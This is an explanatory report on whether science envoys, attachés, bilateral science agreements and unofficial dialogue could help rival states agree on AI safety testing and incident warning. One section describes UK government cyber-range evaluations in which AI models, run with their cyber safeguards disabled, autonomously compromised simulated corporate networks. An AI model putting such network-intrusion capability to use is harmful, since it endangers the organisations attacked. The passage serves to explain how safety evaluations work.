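# Can Science Diplomacy Build Shared International Norms for AI Safety Testing?

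## What are science diplomacy channels, and what would a shared norm for AI testing be?

Science diplomacy means using scientific contacts to support relations between states, and using diplomacy to support scientific cooperation. Governments practise it when they send eminent scientists abroad, post science officers to embassies, sign research agreements, or back meetings of experts. Rival states have talked through such channels before, mainly about nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the same channels could work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Success would mean that the United States, China and others test powerful AI models in ways that give comparable results, and tell one another when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. The question became a practical one in 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI.

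Science diplomacy is centuries old, but the term became popular only after the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *New frontiers in science diplomacy* in 2010. The report grew out of a meeting with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and divided the subject into three dimensions. "Science in diplomacy" is scientific advice to the people who make foreign policy, such as the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. "Diplomacy for science" is what governments do to make joint research possible, as with the international fusion reactor ITER. "Science for diplomacy" is scientific cooperation meant partly to improve relations between countries. The usual example is SESAME, a research facility in Jordan whose founding members include both Israel and Iran.

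People kept confusing the three phrases, and many activities fell under more than one, so the two organisations reduced the scheme to two dimensions in the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025). "Science impacting diplomacy" combines the first and third of the old categories, and "diplomacy impacting science" covers what governments do to research, from funding and visas to sanctions. The categories still overlap. Unofficial dialogue among experts belonged to science for diplomacy in 2010, which should place it in the first new dimension, but the 2025 text discusses it under the second.

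The change of tone matters more for AI than the change of categories. In 2010 the Royal Society wrote that scientific values "are the same the world over". Fifteen years later, the Royal Society and AAAS accepted that leading scientific nations may not always hold the same research values. They described science diplomacy as a tool that can serve rivalry as well as cooperation, and gave US–China competition over AI and semiconductors as a case where science itself adds to the conflict. The historians Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?* that even this new framework oversimplifies the realities of power, politics and expertise.

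The 2025 text also argues that people now apply the label to almost any international collaboration, and that "if science diplomacy is everything, it is nothing". That seems right. A Chinese and an American researcher who write a paper together are doing science, and their contact becomes science diplomacy when a government, or someone trying to influence one, wants something from it besides the paper.

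### Envoys, attachés and agreements

A science envoy is an eminent scientist whom a government sends abroad for a limited term to build scientific ties. In the American programme, the Secretary of State selects the envoys, who typically serve for one year, according to *U.S. Science Envoy Program* by Meridian International Center, which helps the State Department run it. Kramer's *Obama's initiative on science diplomacy expands* (2010) described the posts as unpaid and part-time. Physics Today's *Science envoys five years on* (2015) reported that envoys generally spend only a few weeks in their assigned countries and bring no research money. They travel "as private citizens" (U.S. Department of State, 2022) and so cannot commit the United States to anything, but they do have access to the heads of scientific institutions and to senior officials.

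A science attaché, called a science counsellor in some countries, is an embassy official who handles science and technology. The sending government usually pays, though research centres and universities also second staff. S4D4C's *Science Counsellors, Attachés, Advisers, and Envoys in Embassies*, part of a European training course in science diplomacy, contrasts France, which appoints active scientists, with the United States, which gives the job to diplomats. American science officers report on research and policy in the host country, help US agencies negotiate and carry out agreements, and act as a contact for local officials and specialists. The National Research Council's *Diplomacy for the 21st Century* (2015) found that few of them have a deep scientific background. At the time, six US posts had a full science counsellor, including Beijing and Moscow. Unlike an envoy, an attaché belongs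 to the embassy and can deliver an official message, but only on instructions from home.

A science agreement is a treaty or executive agreement that sets the terms on which two governments' agencies cooperate in science and technology. The United States has 60 of them, with more than 2,000 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The State Department negotiates and oversees the American agreements, though it may have closed its office for this work. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) noted press reports that the department would do so. Most science agreements provide no funding. They settle matters such as access, data, intellectual property and the exchange of instruments in advance, so that agencies don't have to negotiate them again for every project. The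 agreements allow cooperation but don't require it, and some go almost unused for years. Below this level, government laboratories can sign their own informal memoranda, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer*.

### Official talks and unofficial dialogue

Meetings are the remaining channel. Diplomats sort them into numbered "tracks" according to whom the participants speak for. In official talks (Track 1), government representatives speak for their states and can commit them to what they agree. In unofficial dialogue (Track 2), scientists and other experts meet without officials and speak only for themselves. In Track 1.5, officials join the experts, but in a personal capacity. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), stresses that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries the weight of a government-to-government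 meeting.

Track 2 meetings can't commit governments, which is a weakness but also the reason for holding them. An idea that an official suggests in Track 1 counts as an offer, but if an expert suggests it in Track 2, the government at home can take it up or disown it. Unofficial meetings can also continue when official talks break down. Participants in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear weapons and security since 1957, attend as individuals for this reason.

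The drawback is that nothing happens unless someone takes the ideas to people with power. USIP calls the ways of doing this "transfer mechanisms", and they include confidential briefings, memos to ministries and sometimes press articles. Foundations, non-governmental organisations, universities and governments fund the dialogues. In the Middle Eastern and South Asian dialogues that *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2013) examined, these funders were mostly Western. The line between the tracks can blur because some experts arrive with something close to instructions from their government, and an outsider may have no way of telling.

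### One AI test from start to finish

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published one on 1 December 2026 that shows how many decisions go into a single result.

The institute started from the risk that a model could break into an organisation's computer network without human help. To test for this, UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for models to attack. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company, and in April 2026 a model completed it for the first time. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve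 Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route to compromise, so the models had to find ways in that the designers did not know beforehand.

In the next stage, elicitation, testers try to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. When a model fails a test, testers cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacks the skill or they failed to bring it out. UK AISI ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which prevented refusals from causing failures but also means that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

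Each run was scored on whether the model compromised the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs.

Deciding what to do about a score requires a threshold, meaning a result at which a developer or government has said it will act, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Solving a range does not by itself set a threshold. UK AISI judged from these runs that the cyber abilities of AI models had advanced rapidly since April. The last part is the report, in which the testers give the result and the conditions needed to interpret it. Here, those conditions were the disabled safeguards, the absence of anyone defending the network during the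 attack, and a setup error that had given the models extra access at the start.

### Where two honest testers can differ

A second team, equally competent and honest, could easily test the same model and publish a different number.

Budget is probably the largest cause. Every team limits the time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that a run can use. For a long time the limit hardly mattered, because models got stuck early. Since November 2025, however, UK AISI and the security company Irregular have found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cyber tests. According to the news site The Decoder, in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the institute's rule of thumb is that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes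 a human expert one minute, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a one-week task. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, so a team that stops each run at a few million tokens will likely record a failure and learn little about whether the model has the skill.

A model's name may not identify which version a team tested, either. UK AISI reran its ranges on a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training). This checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before. Two reports on "Mythos Preview" could therefore describe systems of different ability.

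Luck can also make test results differ. In the same round of tests, GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which looks half as good as six. But by the binomial formula, a model with a true success rate of 45% has a 26% chance of succeeding in six or more of ten attempts, and a 27% chance of succeeding in three or fewer. Two teams could therefore test the same model without error and publish those two different scores.

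Some differences are matters of judgement. After a setup error like the one in Zero Energy, one team might publish the runs with a note, while another might discard them and start again. One might count a crashed run as a failure, and another might leave it out. Friendly laboratories can resolve these differences with a phone call, but each unexplained gap gives rival governments a reason to suspect that the other side has tuned its tests to favour its own companies.

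### Norm, technical standard and treaty

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and it doesn't need a signed agreement. A rough sign that a norm exists is that a state that breaks it feels the need to deny the act or make excuses. A technical standard is a written specification of how to make, do or measure something, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law.

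Rescue at sea involves a norm, a technical standard and treaties. The norm is sailors' expectation that they will help one another's ships in distress, which existed long before any government wrote it down. The technical standard specifies the radio signal for an emergency beacon. The treaties oblige states to require their ships' masters to give help.

In US law, "treaty" normally means an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service points out that the science agreement with China is not a treaty in this sense, although both governments signed it. US regulations, published online in the eCFR, also treat binding international agreements separately from non-binding instruments. Much of what governments say to each other about AI could be non-binding, but it could still have value, since norms often grow out of texts that nobody could enforce.

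A shared norm for AI testing would be, roughly, an expectation that governments whose companies build the most capable models ensure that competent people test those models for dangerous abilities, in a way that people in other countries can interpret. These governments would also be expected to warn others of serious incidents. Technical standards would have to define what makes a test interpretable abroad. A treaty might or might not follow.

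### Five levels of agreement

Governments can agree on AI testing to varying degrees. The five levels below run from the least demanding to the most, and later sections assess every channel against them.

| Level | An everyday example | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared terms | Sailors of different nations mean the same wind when they log "force 8" | Both sides mean the same thing by "evaluation" or "serious incident" |
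| 2. Exchanged methods | Two bakers swap recipes, and each goes on baking as before | Testing bodies show each other their tasks, budgets and scoring rules |
| 3. Comparable results | One thermometer reads 68°F and another 20°C, and anyone can work out that the rooms are equally warm | Each side can tell from the other's score roughly what its own testers would have found |
| 4. Acceptance of each other's results | A country lets visitors drive on a foreign licence without a new driving test | One government relies on the other's test and does not repeat it |
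| 5. A duty to test or notify | Owners must take their cars for inspection, and drivers must report a crash that injures someone | Governments commit themselves to test certain models, or to warn each other of serious incidents |

The first four levels mostly build on one another. For example, a government has little reason to trust foreign test results until it knows how they compare with its own. The fifth level, incident warning, depends less on the others. Two governments could promise to warn each other of serious AI incidents once they agreed on what counts as one, even if their testers had never shared a method. It makes sense to judge testing and incident warning separately, because a channel may make progress on only one of them.

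If scientists at an unofficial meeting agree on a definition of "serious incident", they have proposed a shared term. Governments reach the first level only when they, or their testing bodies, start using the definition.

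## What have science envoys and science attachés achieved?

The US Science Envoy Program began as outreach to the Muslim world. Republican Senator Richard Lugar proposed it in April 2009. *My Activities as United States Science Envoy* (Hotez, 2015) recounts Lugar's observation that people admire American science even in countries that oppose American foreign policy. In a speech in Cairo that June, President Obama promised "a new beginning" with Muslims and announced envoys who would work on energy, green jobs, digital records, clean water and crops. In November, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton named as the first three envoys Bruce Alberts, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences; Elias Zerhouni, a former director of the National Institutes of Health; and Ahmed Zewail, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. According to Physics Today's *Clinton names science envoys* (2009), she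 also promised more science officers at US embassies.

The trips were short. The White House's *Second US Science Envoy Begins Travel* (2010) announced one of the first, a ten-day trip to France, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Clinton soon added countries without Muslim majorities, and by early 2015 the programme had sent 13 envoys to 30 countries. Meridian International Center now counts 34 envoys and more than 70 countries.

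The State Department does little to prepare envoys for diplomacy. Stephanie Diem, a fusion physicist and 2024 envoy, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Norman E. Alexander Family M Foundation Forum on Science and Foreign Policy* in November 2024. When the chair asked whether envoys receive training before they leave, she answered "Absolutely not". Officials do brief them, and someone at the department explained "academic research security" to Diem when she did not know what it meant. An envoy discussing AI testing with a rival government would need to know a good deal about research security from the start.

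### What came of the visits

Alberts's work in Indonesia is the best-documented case. He doubted the idea at first because in the late 1990s he had watched American and South African officials spend weeks on an elaborate agreement that the US side then failed to fund. This time, a White House staffer found $200,000 in a State Department fund before he left. After consulting leading Indonesian scientists, Alberts used the money for a three-day symposium for 40 American and 40 Indonesian scientists, most of them in their thirties.

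Physics Today reported that by April 2015 Indonesia had hosted three more symposia and a fifth was due that year. Six young scientists from each country organised each symposium, and participants could apply for US grants to work together afterwards. Alberts's term had ended in 2011, but he kept travelling to Indonesia on his own initiative. *United States Science Envoy*, a page on his website, describes the creation of the Indonesian Science Fund in 2016 as the culmination of this work. The symposia and the fund are real results, but it is harder to say how much credit Alberts deserves for the fund, since Indonesian scientists and officials had their own reasons to want one.

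Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, met the prime ministers of Malaysia, Vietnam and Bangladesh. She urged NSF to lend Malaysia an employee for three months to help set up a similar agency, which would fund projects proposed by researchers. In 2015 Physics Today still described the Malaysian agency as a plan. Colwell also helped negotiate a science agreement with Malaysia, according to Jonathan Margolis, the State Department official then responsible for science. He also credited Susan Hockfield, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with speeding up joint work with Turkey on seismology and basic research. Margolis was defending his own programme, and nobody outside the department seems to have checked either claim.

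Other envoys reported fewer results, or reported too early for the results to be clear. Bernard Amadei, an engineer, went to Pakistan three times and helped organise a conference on technology businesses for 300 young scientists and engineers. Hotez, a vaccine researcher, visited Morocco and Saudi Arabia in early 2015 and proposed that their institutes develop vaccines with his own in Houston. Six months into his term, he was "hopeful" of important results.

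Alberts thought the programme was poorly designed. He told Physics Today that a one-year term was too short and that an envoy with as many as five countries to cover could become "pretty meaningless". He credited his own success in Indonesia largely to two science fellows who happened to be working at the US development agency's mission in Jakarta. None of the agency's 89 other missions had an explicit science track in its plans. The State Department replied that it now gave envoys no more than three countries and planned no other changes. Margolis went further, saying that "every envoy we've sent out has been remarkably successful". His evidence was that envoys meet the heads of scientific institutions and government bodies and receive exceptional press coverage.

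Margolis and Alberts measured success differently. By Margolis's measure, an envoy can succeed in a week, because a famous scientist gets meetings that an ordinary diplomat doesn't. By Alberts's measure, an envoy succeeds if something still exists after he or she has gone home, and in Indonesia that took money, resident staff and about six years. Making AI tests comparable would require the same things. Two testing bodies would have to meet repeatedly, compare their methods and repeat the comparison whenever the models changed. No unpaid envoy could manage that in a few weeks a year.

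### Did any envoy work with a rival state?

No complete list of destinations seems to be public, but announcements and the envoys' own accounts give a fair picture.

| Envoy | Destination or region | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Gast | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | Chemical engineering |
| Gebisa Ejeta | Ethiopia, South Africa, Tanzania | Crops |
| Geraldine Richmond | Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos | Women in science, water, health |
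| Arun Majumdar | Poland and the Baltic states | Energy |
| Margaret Leinen | Latin America, East Asia, the Pacific | Ocean science |
| Thomas Lovejoy | Latin America, East Asia, the Pacific | Biodiversity and wildlife |
| Dawn Wright | Cabo Verde | Ocean mapping |
| Stephanie Diem | Italy, Germany | Fusion energy |
| Prineha Narang | None announced | Quantum technology |
| Rumman Chowdhury | "Emerging markets" | Artificial intelligence |

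China and Russia do not appear by name. They are also missing from the regions that Meridian International Center lists, but so are Poland and the Baltic states, where Majumdar certainly had an assignment, so Meridian's list doesn't rule out assignments in China or Russia. The entries for East Asia could include China. But Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Scripps Oceanography Director Named Science Envoy by U.S. Department of State* gives Leinen's field as ocean science, and UC San Diego gives Lovejoy's as wildlife conservation. If either went to China, it was not to discuss a technology over which the US and Chinese governments were competing.

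The State Department assigned its early science envoys to countries. In December 2014 it began to appoint some by theme, starting with the oceans, and it added quantum technology in 2023 and AI and fusion in 2024. It named no countries when it introduced Narang as its quantum envoy. Diem, the fusion envoy, is known to have visited American allies, and she planned to visit Latin America and North Africa next.

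So the public record contains no case of an envoy working with China or Russia on a contested technology, although Narang's travels are the main gap in that record. This is not surprising, because Margolis thought envoys were most useful where a scientific relationship was just starting or had gone quiet, and neither describes the United States and China. Fusion, Diem's field, suggests that rivals can start to work together when their leaders agree first and scientists do the work afterwards. In 1985 President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for international collaboration on fusion in a joint statement, and the project that followed, ITER, now includes China and Russia.

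### The envoy for AI

In March 2024 the State Department named Rumman Chowdhury as its first science envoy for AI. She ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public audits and evaluations of AI models, and had earlier led a team at Twitter that studied the company's algorithms for bias and other harms.

There is little sign that she used this knowledge to bring governments' tests closer together. Rumman Chowdhury's website describes the role as taking part in global AI governance "with a focus on emerging markets". AI for Good's *Views from the Summit* lists an interview she gave as the US envoy at a 2024 United Nations summit on the uses of AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rumman Chowdhury* lists an article she published in Foreign Policy magazine, in which she argued that discussions of AI governance had not fully accommodated the needs of "global majority" countries, roughly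 those outside the rich West. There seems to be no public account of particular trips she made as envoy, or of any agreement on testing that followed.

Nobody had asked Rumman Chowdhury to negotiate with China, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. Nextgov/FCW's *State selects 4 new Science Envoys* presented her appointment as part of an effort to spread common standards and ethics among friendly countries while China tried to dominate AI. Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury* now describes her post in the past tense, and the State Department does not appear to have named a successor.

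The US State Department may not have named any new science envoys since the four it announced in 2024. In that announcement, carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, the department said that the four followed 30 predecessors, which makes 34 in total. Meridian International Center gave the same total in 2026. Wright had said at the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024 that the programme was non-partisan and would continue under any president. In late April 2025, however, the department told staff of the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which managed the programme, that their office would probably close. McKenzie (2025) wrote in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office* that the envoys' future was unclear.

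The office closed in July 2025. FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* reported that it lost roughly 17 people. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy was due to take over the office's work, but some of the bureau's own staff lost their jobs the same day. In some cases, officials who expected to leave had just handed their duties to colleagues who then received layoff notices too. Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) reported that the bureau had planned to take on AI specialists and quantum scientists from offices that were now largely gone. The department said it had protected its core functions and that many of the closed offices were outdated or duplicated others.

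Matishak (2026) reports in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that the reshuffle also split the bureau into three. Meridian International Center still describes the envoy programme in the present tense, so it may still formally exist. A government that wanted to revive it for AI would have to replace many of the staff who used to plan and follow up the trips.

### Attachés and embassy scientists

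Science attachés have a longer history than science envoys. Britain opened a scientific office in Washington in 1941 to exchange wartime research. In 1950, a State Department report led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended posting scientists to American embassies. Attachés live in their host country, usually for years, and have an embassy's support. Alberts found these advantages missing from most of his fellow envoys' postings.

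Britain's network is the best described. In 2015 the UK Science and Innovation Network had 90 officers in 28 countries, and the foreign and business ministries shared the cost. The officers introduce British researchers and companies to foreign partners, look for joint funding, and support talks between governments. The network, which the government has since renamed the UK Science and Technology Network (2026), publishes "impact stories", several of which concern AI. Officers in France helped bring about a memorandum on AI and digital research, and those in Japan helped with a £3 million joint call for research on AI and society. A programme with Italy supports visiting researchers who work on trustworthy AI.

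All three partners are friends of Britain. In the stories listed by the UK Science and Innovation Network (2024), the clearest contact with a rival is a series of webinars on Arctic science that the network ran with Russia in 2020 and 2021. Its log of updates also lists several stories from China without giving their subjects. The webinars are at least evidence that attachés can keep scientists in touch across a political divide when the topic is not in dispute.

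The United States fills gaps in its embassies' knowledge through the Embassy Science Fellows programme, in which an embassy proposes a project and a federal agency lends it a scientist. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Embassy Science Fellows Program*, more than 700 scientists have gone to more than 70 embassies and consulates since 2001. The home agency pays the scientist's salary and travel there, while the embassy provides housing and local transport. Some fellows now work partly or entirely online. Academics and company researchers cannot apply. Physics Today's *Government scientists do stints in embassies* explained in the programme's early years that security clearances for outsiders were too costly and complicated.

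These fellowships could suit AI testing better than the envoy programme does, because an embassy could request a government scientist who evaluates AI models and already understands research security. But projects must involve "trusted partners" and closely match the administration's priorities, so a Chinese AI laboratory seems unlikely to qualify. The now-closed cooperation office also managed these fellowships, although the department still invites applications.

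### Do attachés gather technology for their own state?

Host governments have long suspected that a science attaché's real job is to collect technology. The most detailed evidence concerns China. Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied 642 reports that the science sections of Chinese embassies and consulates filed between 2015 and 2020. They counted the technologies in the reports by type and country of origin, and concluded that the diplomats act as brokers in a wider strategy to acquire foreign technology.

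This brokering takes place both in China and abroad. At home, officials of the Ministry of Science and Technology talk to companies and track the scientific bottlenecks that hold the country back. Abroad, science diplomats in 52 countries watch for breakthroughs, stay in touch with overseas scientists, and identify foreign investments that Chinese firms might make. CSET describes these diplomats as the overseas arm of the ministry's international cooperation department.

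The embassies wrote the reports themselves, so the reports are strong evidence of what the diplomats looked for but weaker evidence of what China obtained. Finding an investment opportunity is also not theft. Other countries' attachés do some of the same things. American science officers report home on research in the host country, and the British network puts "commercial benefit for the UK" first among the results it looks for. According to CSET, the Chinese system differs in how directly it connects the needs of domestic companies to searches abroad.

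For AI testing, however, the suspicion matters even if every attaché obeys the law. The answers to ordinary questions about a test, such as which tasks a model failed or how much computing time it needed, also show how capable the model is. A British or American official asked such questions by a Chinese science counsellor would have good reason to wonder where the answers were going, as would a Chinese official asked by an American. Attachés can still deliver documents that both governments have cleared for release, but the informal conversation that makes them useful in oceanography would be much harder to have about AI.

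### How much of this has anyone measured?

There is little independent evidence on either channel. The National Research Council's 2015 study of the State Department covered staffing and scientific expertise, which can show whether embassies are equipped for the work but not what the work achieved. The British network chooses and writes its own impact stories. The Innovation and Research Caucus (2025) praises a programme with France on offshore wind and marine energy for delivering commercial benefits, leveraging research funding and influencing policy. The network presents its own successes under the same three headings, so this praise adds little independent support.

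Evaluators can assess a programme that spends enough money to leave records. Carden, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Newton Fund Evaluation*, assessed the progress of a British fund that had spent about £642 million on joint research with 16 middle-income countries. But an attaché's contribution is often an introduction or a timely phone call, and an evaluator would struggle to work out what would have happened without it. Attachés may still achieve something, but because their work is so hard to evaluate, most claims about their influence rest on their employers' word.

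Neither science envoys nor science attachés have demonstrably moved rival states to even the first of the five levels of agreement, which is shared terms for AI testing. Chowdhury had the expertise to propose a common vocabulary, but there is no record of two governments adopting one because of her. The British memorandum with France and the exchange with Italy are both between allies. They deal with AI research, which might one day help testers agree on terms or methods, but nothing published suggests that it has yet.

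Attachés could plausibly help with the second level, exchanged methods, by finding the right people in a foreign testing body and arranging the first meeting. Envoys could help where a country has no such body yet and needs advice on setting one up, much as Colwell offered in Malaysia. Neither can produce comparable results, because testers have to do that by running their tests on the same models. Governments must decide whether to accept another state's results or promise to test and notify. Attachés might still help carry out a promise to notify, since a specialist who lives in the country may hear of trouble early and know whom to call. The US posted disease-control staff to Beijing partly for that purpose.

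American policy has been moving away from this kind of patient work. In *Allies or Adversaries?*, Srdanovic (2026) found that the White House's 2027 budget request shifts from building institutions with other countries towards a more transactional approach that puts strategic competition first. The request would cut funding for NSF's international office from $48 million in 2025 to $2.74 million, too little to make any grants. Congress decides the final amount.

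## What have science agreements between rival states achieved?

A science agreement can outlast several governments. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China science agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The two countries were not yet rivals in technology. The United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service, and China lagged behind most developed countries in science. By 2021 China ranked second in the world for research spending. The agreement's later years therefore give some idea of how an agreement between unequal partners works once they become competitors.

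### How the agreement works

*U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (1979), the original text as reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, has only eleven articles. It names seven fields, from agriculture to engineering, and lets the two sides add others. The activities it allows range from student exchanges to "joint research, development and testing". Each government promises its "best efforts" to let the other's researchers and equipment in and out, and to give the researchers access to institutions, data and materials. The partners decide who pays for each project, and all activities depend on funds being available.

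An agency that wants to cooperate then signs its own protocol with a Chinese counterpart. A list published by the National Academies gives a protocol on high-energy physics the same date as the agreement itself. On 8 May 1979 the US National Bureau of Standards signed another, on standards and metrology (the science of measurement), with two Chinese state bureaus. The US bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. By 2024 there were roughly 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements, and standards and metrology were still among the subjects.

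### What the joint work produced

The best-known result concerns birth defects. From 1993 to 1995, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Beijing Medical University studied a campaign that offered Chinese women a daily pill with 400 micrograms of folic acid, a B vitamin. Berry, Li and colleagues published the outcomes of almost 250,000 pregnancies in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1999. In northern China, serious defects of the brain and spine affected 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 per 1,000 among women who took it around the time of conception. In the south, the rates were 1.0 without the pills and 0.6 with them. The women chose whether to take the pills, so this was not a randomised trial. But a British trial had already shown that a much larger dose protected women at high risk, and the Chinese data showed that a small dose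 helped women in general.

*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by two China specialists at the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the study with helping to prevent "millions" of birth defects, though it gives no calculation. It also credits joint work with improving the seasonal flu vaccine and helping China contain HIV.

Energy was the other large field. The US–China Clean Energy Research Center, agreed in 2009, ran for ten years and involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies. The Quincy Institute's *Bridging the Divide*, which argued for renewing the US–China science agreement, lists advances in battery storage and electricity grid design among the agreement's results. Until recently, the agreement's defenders also counted AI research among its successes. The same list includes joint work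 on semiconductors and on data science, which it says led to advances in natural language processing and computer vision.

It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused. American and Chinese scientists also cooperated through universities, which had their own reasons. The folic acid study is a stronger case for the agreement's effect, because a US government agency could hardly have worked in Chinese provinces for years without an arrangement between the two governments.

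### Complaints about patents and data

American critics think China gained more from the agreement than the United States did. In 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. A later count found 1,020 US patents, granted between 2010 and early 2024, that had at least one inventor based in China and some US government funding. The Department of Health and Human Services had helped fund 356 of them and the Pentagon 92. But this count covers all US government funding, whether or not the agreement was involved, and the Quincy Institute notes that nobody suggested the Chinese researchers had broken US law.

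Part of the trouble was that the agreement called for the two sides to share inventions fairly, while a Chinese regulation gave improvements made in China to the Chinese partner. China IPR, a blog by a specialist in Chinese patent law, points out that the ministry that negotiated the science agreement had no power to change this regulation, because the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued it. Beijing revised the regulation in March 2019, a year after the United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization. An AI testing body that promised to share its results could run into the same problem if a more powerful part of its government classified the results.

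The complaints about data are more serious for AI testing because it would depend on each side being open about unwelcome findings. China reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Martina and Brunnstrom (2024) reported in *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* that when the agreement came up for renewal, a State Department official still spoke of a "complete lack of transparency" in much Chinese scientific work.

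The claim that the agreement helped China's military is harder to assess. Members of Congress objected, for example, to a US Department of Agriculture project that analysed drone images to plan irrigation, because armed forces could use the same technique. An earlier State Department analysis, kept online by the USC US-China Institute, found no militarily useful technology that China had acquired "with any degree of certainty" through the agreement. However, the department managed the agreement it was judging, and knowledge that spreads through joint research can rarely be traced with certainty.

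### The renewal of 2024

The agreement had been in difficulty before, although supporters often describe its earlier renewals as routine five-year events. In 2016 the two governments extended it for only a year while they negotiated over intellectual property, according to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. It then expired in October 2017. In a protocol signed in January 2018, both governments recognised the lapse and revived the agreement retroactively for six months (U.S. State Department, *Scientific and Technological Cooperation*, 2018). A full renewal with new patent rules followed that September.

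The American and Chinese governments extended their science agreement for six months in August 2023 and for another six in February 2024, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. Republicans on the House of Representatives' China committee wanted it to end. More than a thousand American scientists had backed a letter supporting it (Jamir, 2024). On 13 December, five weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the two governments signed a protocol in Beijing that amended the agreement and extended it for five years from the date it had lapsed.

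A State Department official said that joint work had not stopped abruptly during the gap. That could mean the agreement matters less than its supporters believe, or that the agencies expected a renewal and kept working. The gap lasted less than four months, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

The United States asked for the main changes, which the table compares with the original text.

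| Subject | 1979 text | After the 2024 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Agencies, universities and other bodies | Government agencies only |
| Fields | Seven named fields, plus any others both sides agree on | Basic research, without "critical and emerging technologies", according to US officials |
| Researcher safety | Nothing | Neither side should arbitrarily detain, harass or threaten researchers, or stop them from leaving |
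| Data | Best efforts to give access | The same promise, plus an annex on openness and reciprocity |
| Disputes | Nothing | A procedure for settling them, with termination possible if it fails |

The changes are weaker than they look. The promise of access to places, institutions and data, which CSIS presents as part of the 2024 revision, repeats Article 7 of the 1979 text almost word for word, and the complaints about Chinese data arose while that article was in force. The ban on arbitrary detention is new, but it uses "should", whereas the access clause uses "shall", the usual word for a legal duty. Wang and Hao reported in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that Beijing was also concerned about the safety and equal treatment of Chinese scientists in the United States.

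The data annex gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they choose to, but it doesn't settle what happens when Chinese law bars the data from leaving the country. VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* noted that it was not yet clear how the agreement would protect American researchers who took Chinese data abroad. VOA also described a clause that allows either side to cancel a project over "bad faith action", while an AFP report carried by Energy Daily described an exit clause for non-compliance.

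Every new project also needs approval in Washington. The State Department weighs the risks and benefits of an agency's proposal, and then the White House leads a wider review.

### Does the exclusion cover AI safety testing?

The exclusion is usually quoted from a State Department statement, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) printed as "This Agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." CSIS and China IPR quote articles of the agreement, but neither quotes one that mentions AI. Whether the exclusion covers AI therefore depends largely on how officials interpret that sentence.

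On a narrow reading, the two governments are allowed to test AI together but not to build it together, because the sentence is about development and a test measures a model that already exists. The 1979 text lists "development" and "testing" as separate activities, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference. The department also interprets basic research fairly broadly. Its example was data from earthquake sensors, and it expected the agreement to support work on tsunami warnings, air quality and flu. All of these involve measuring a danger and telling others about it, and AI safety testing has much the same purpose.

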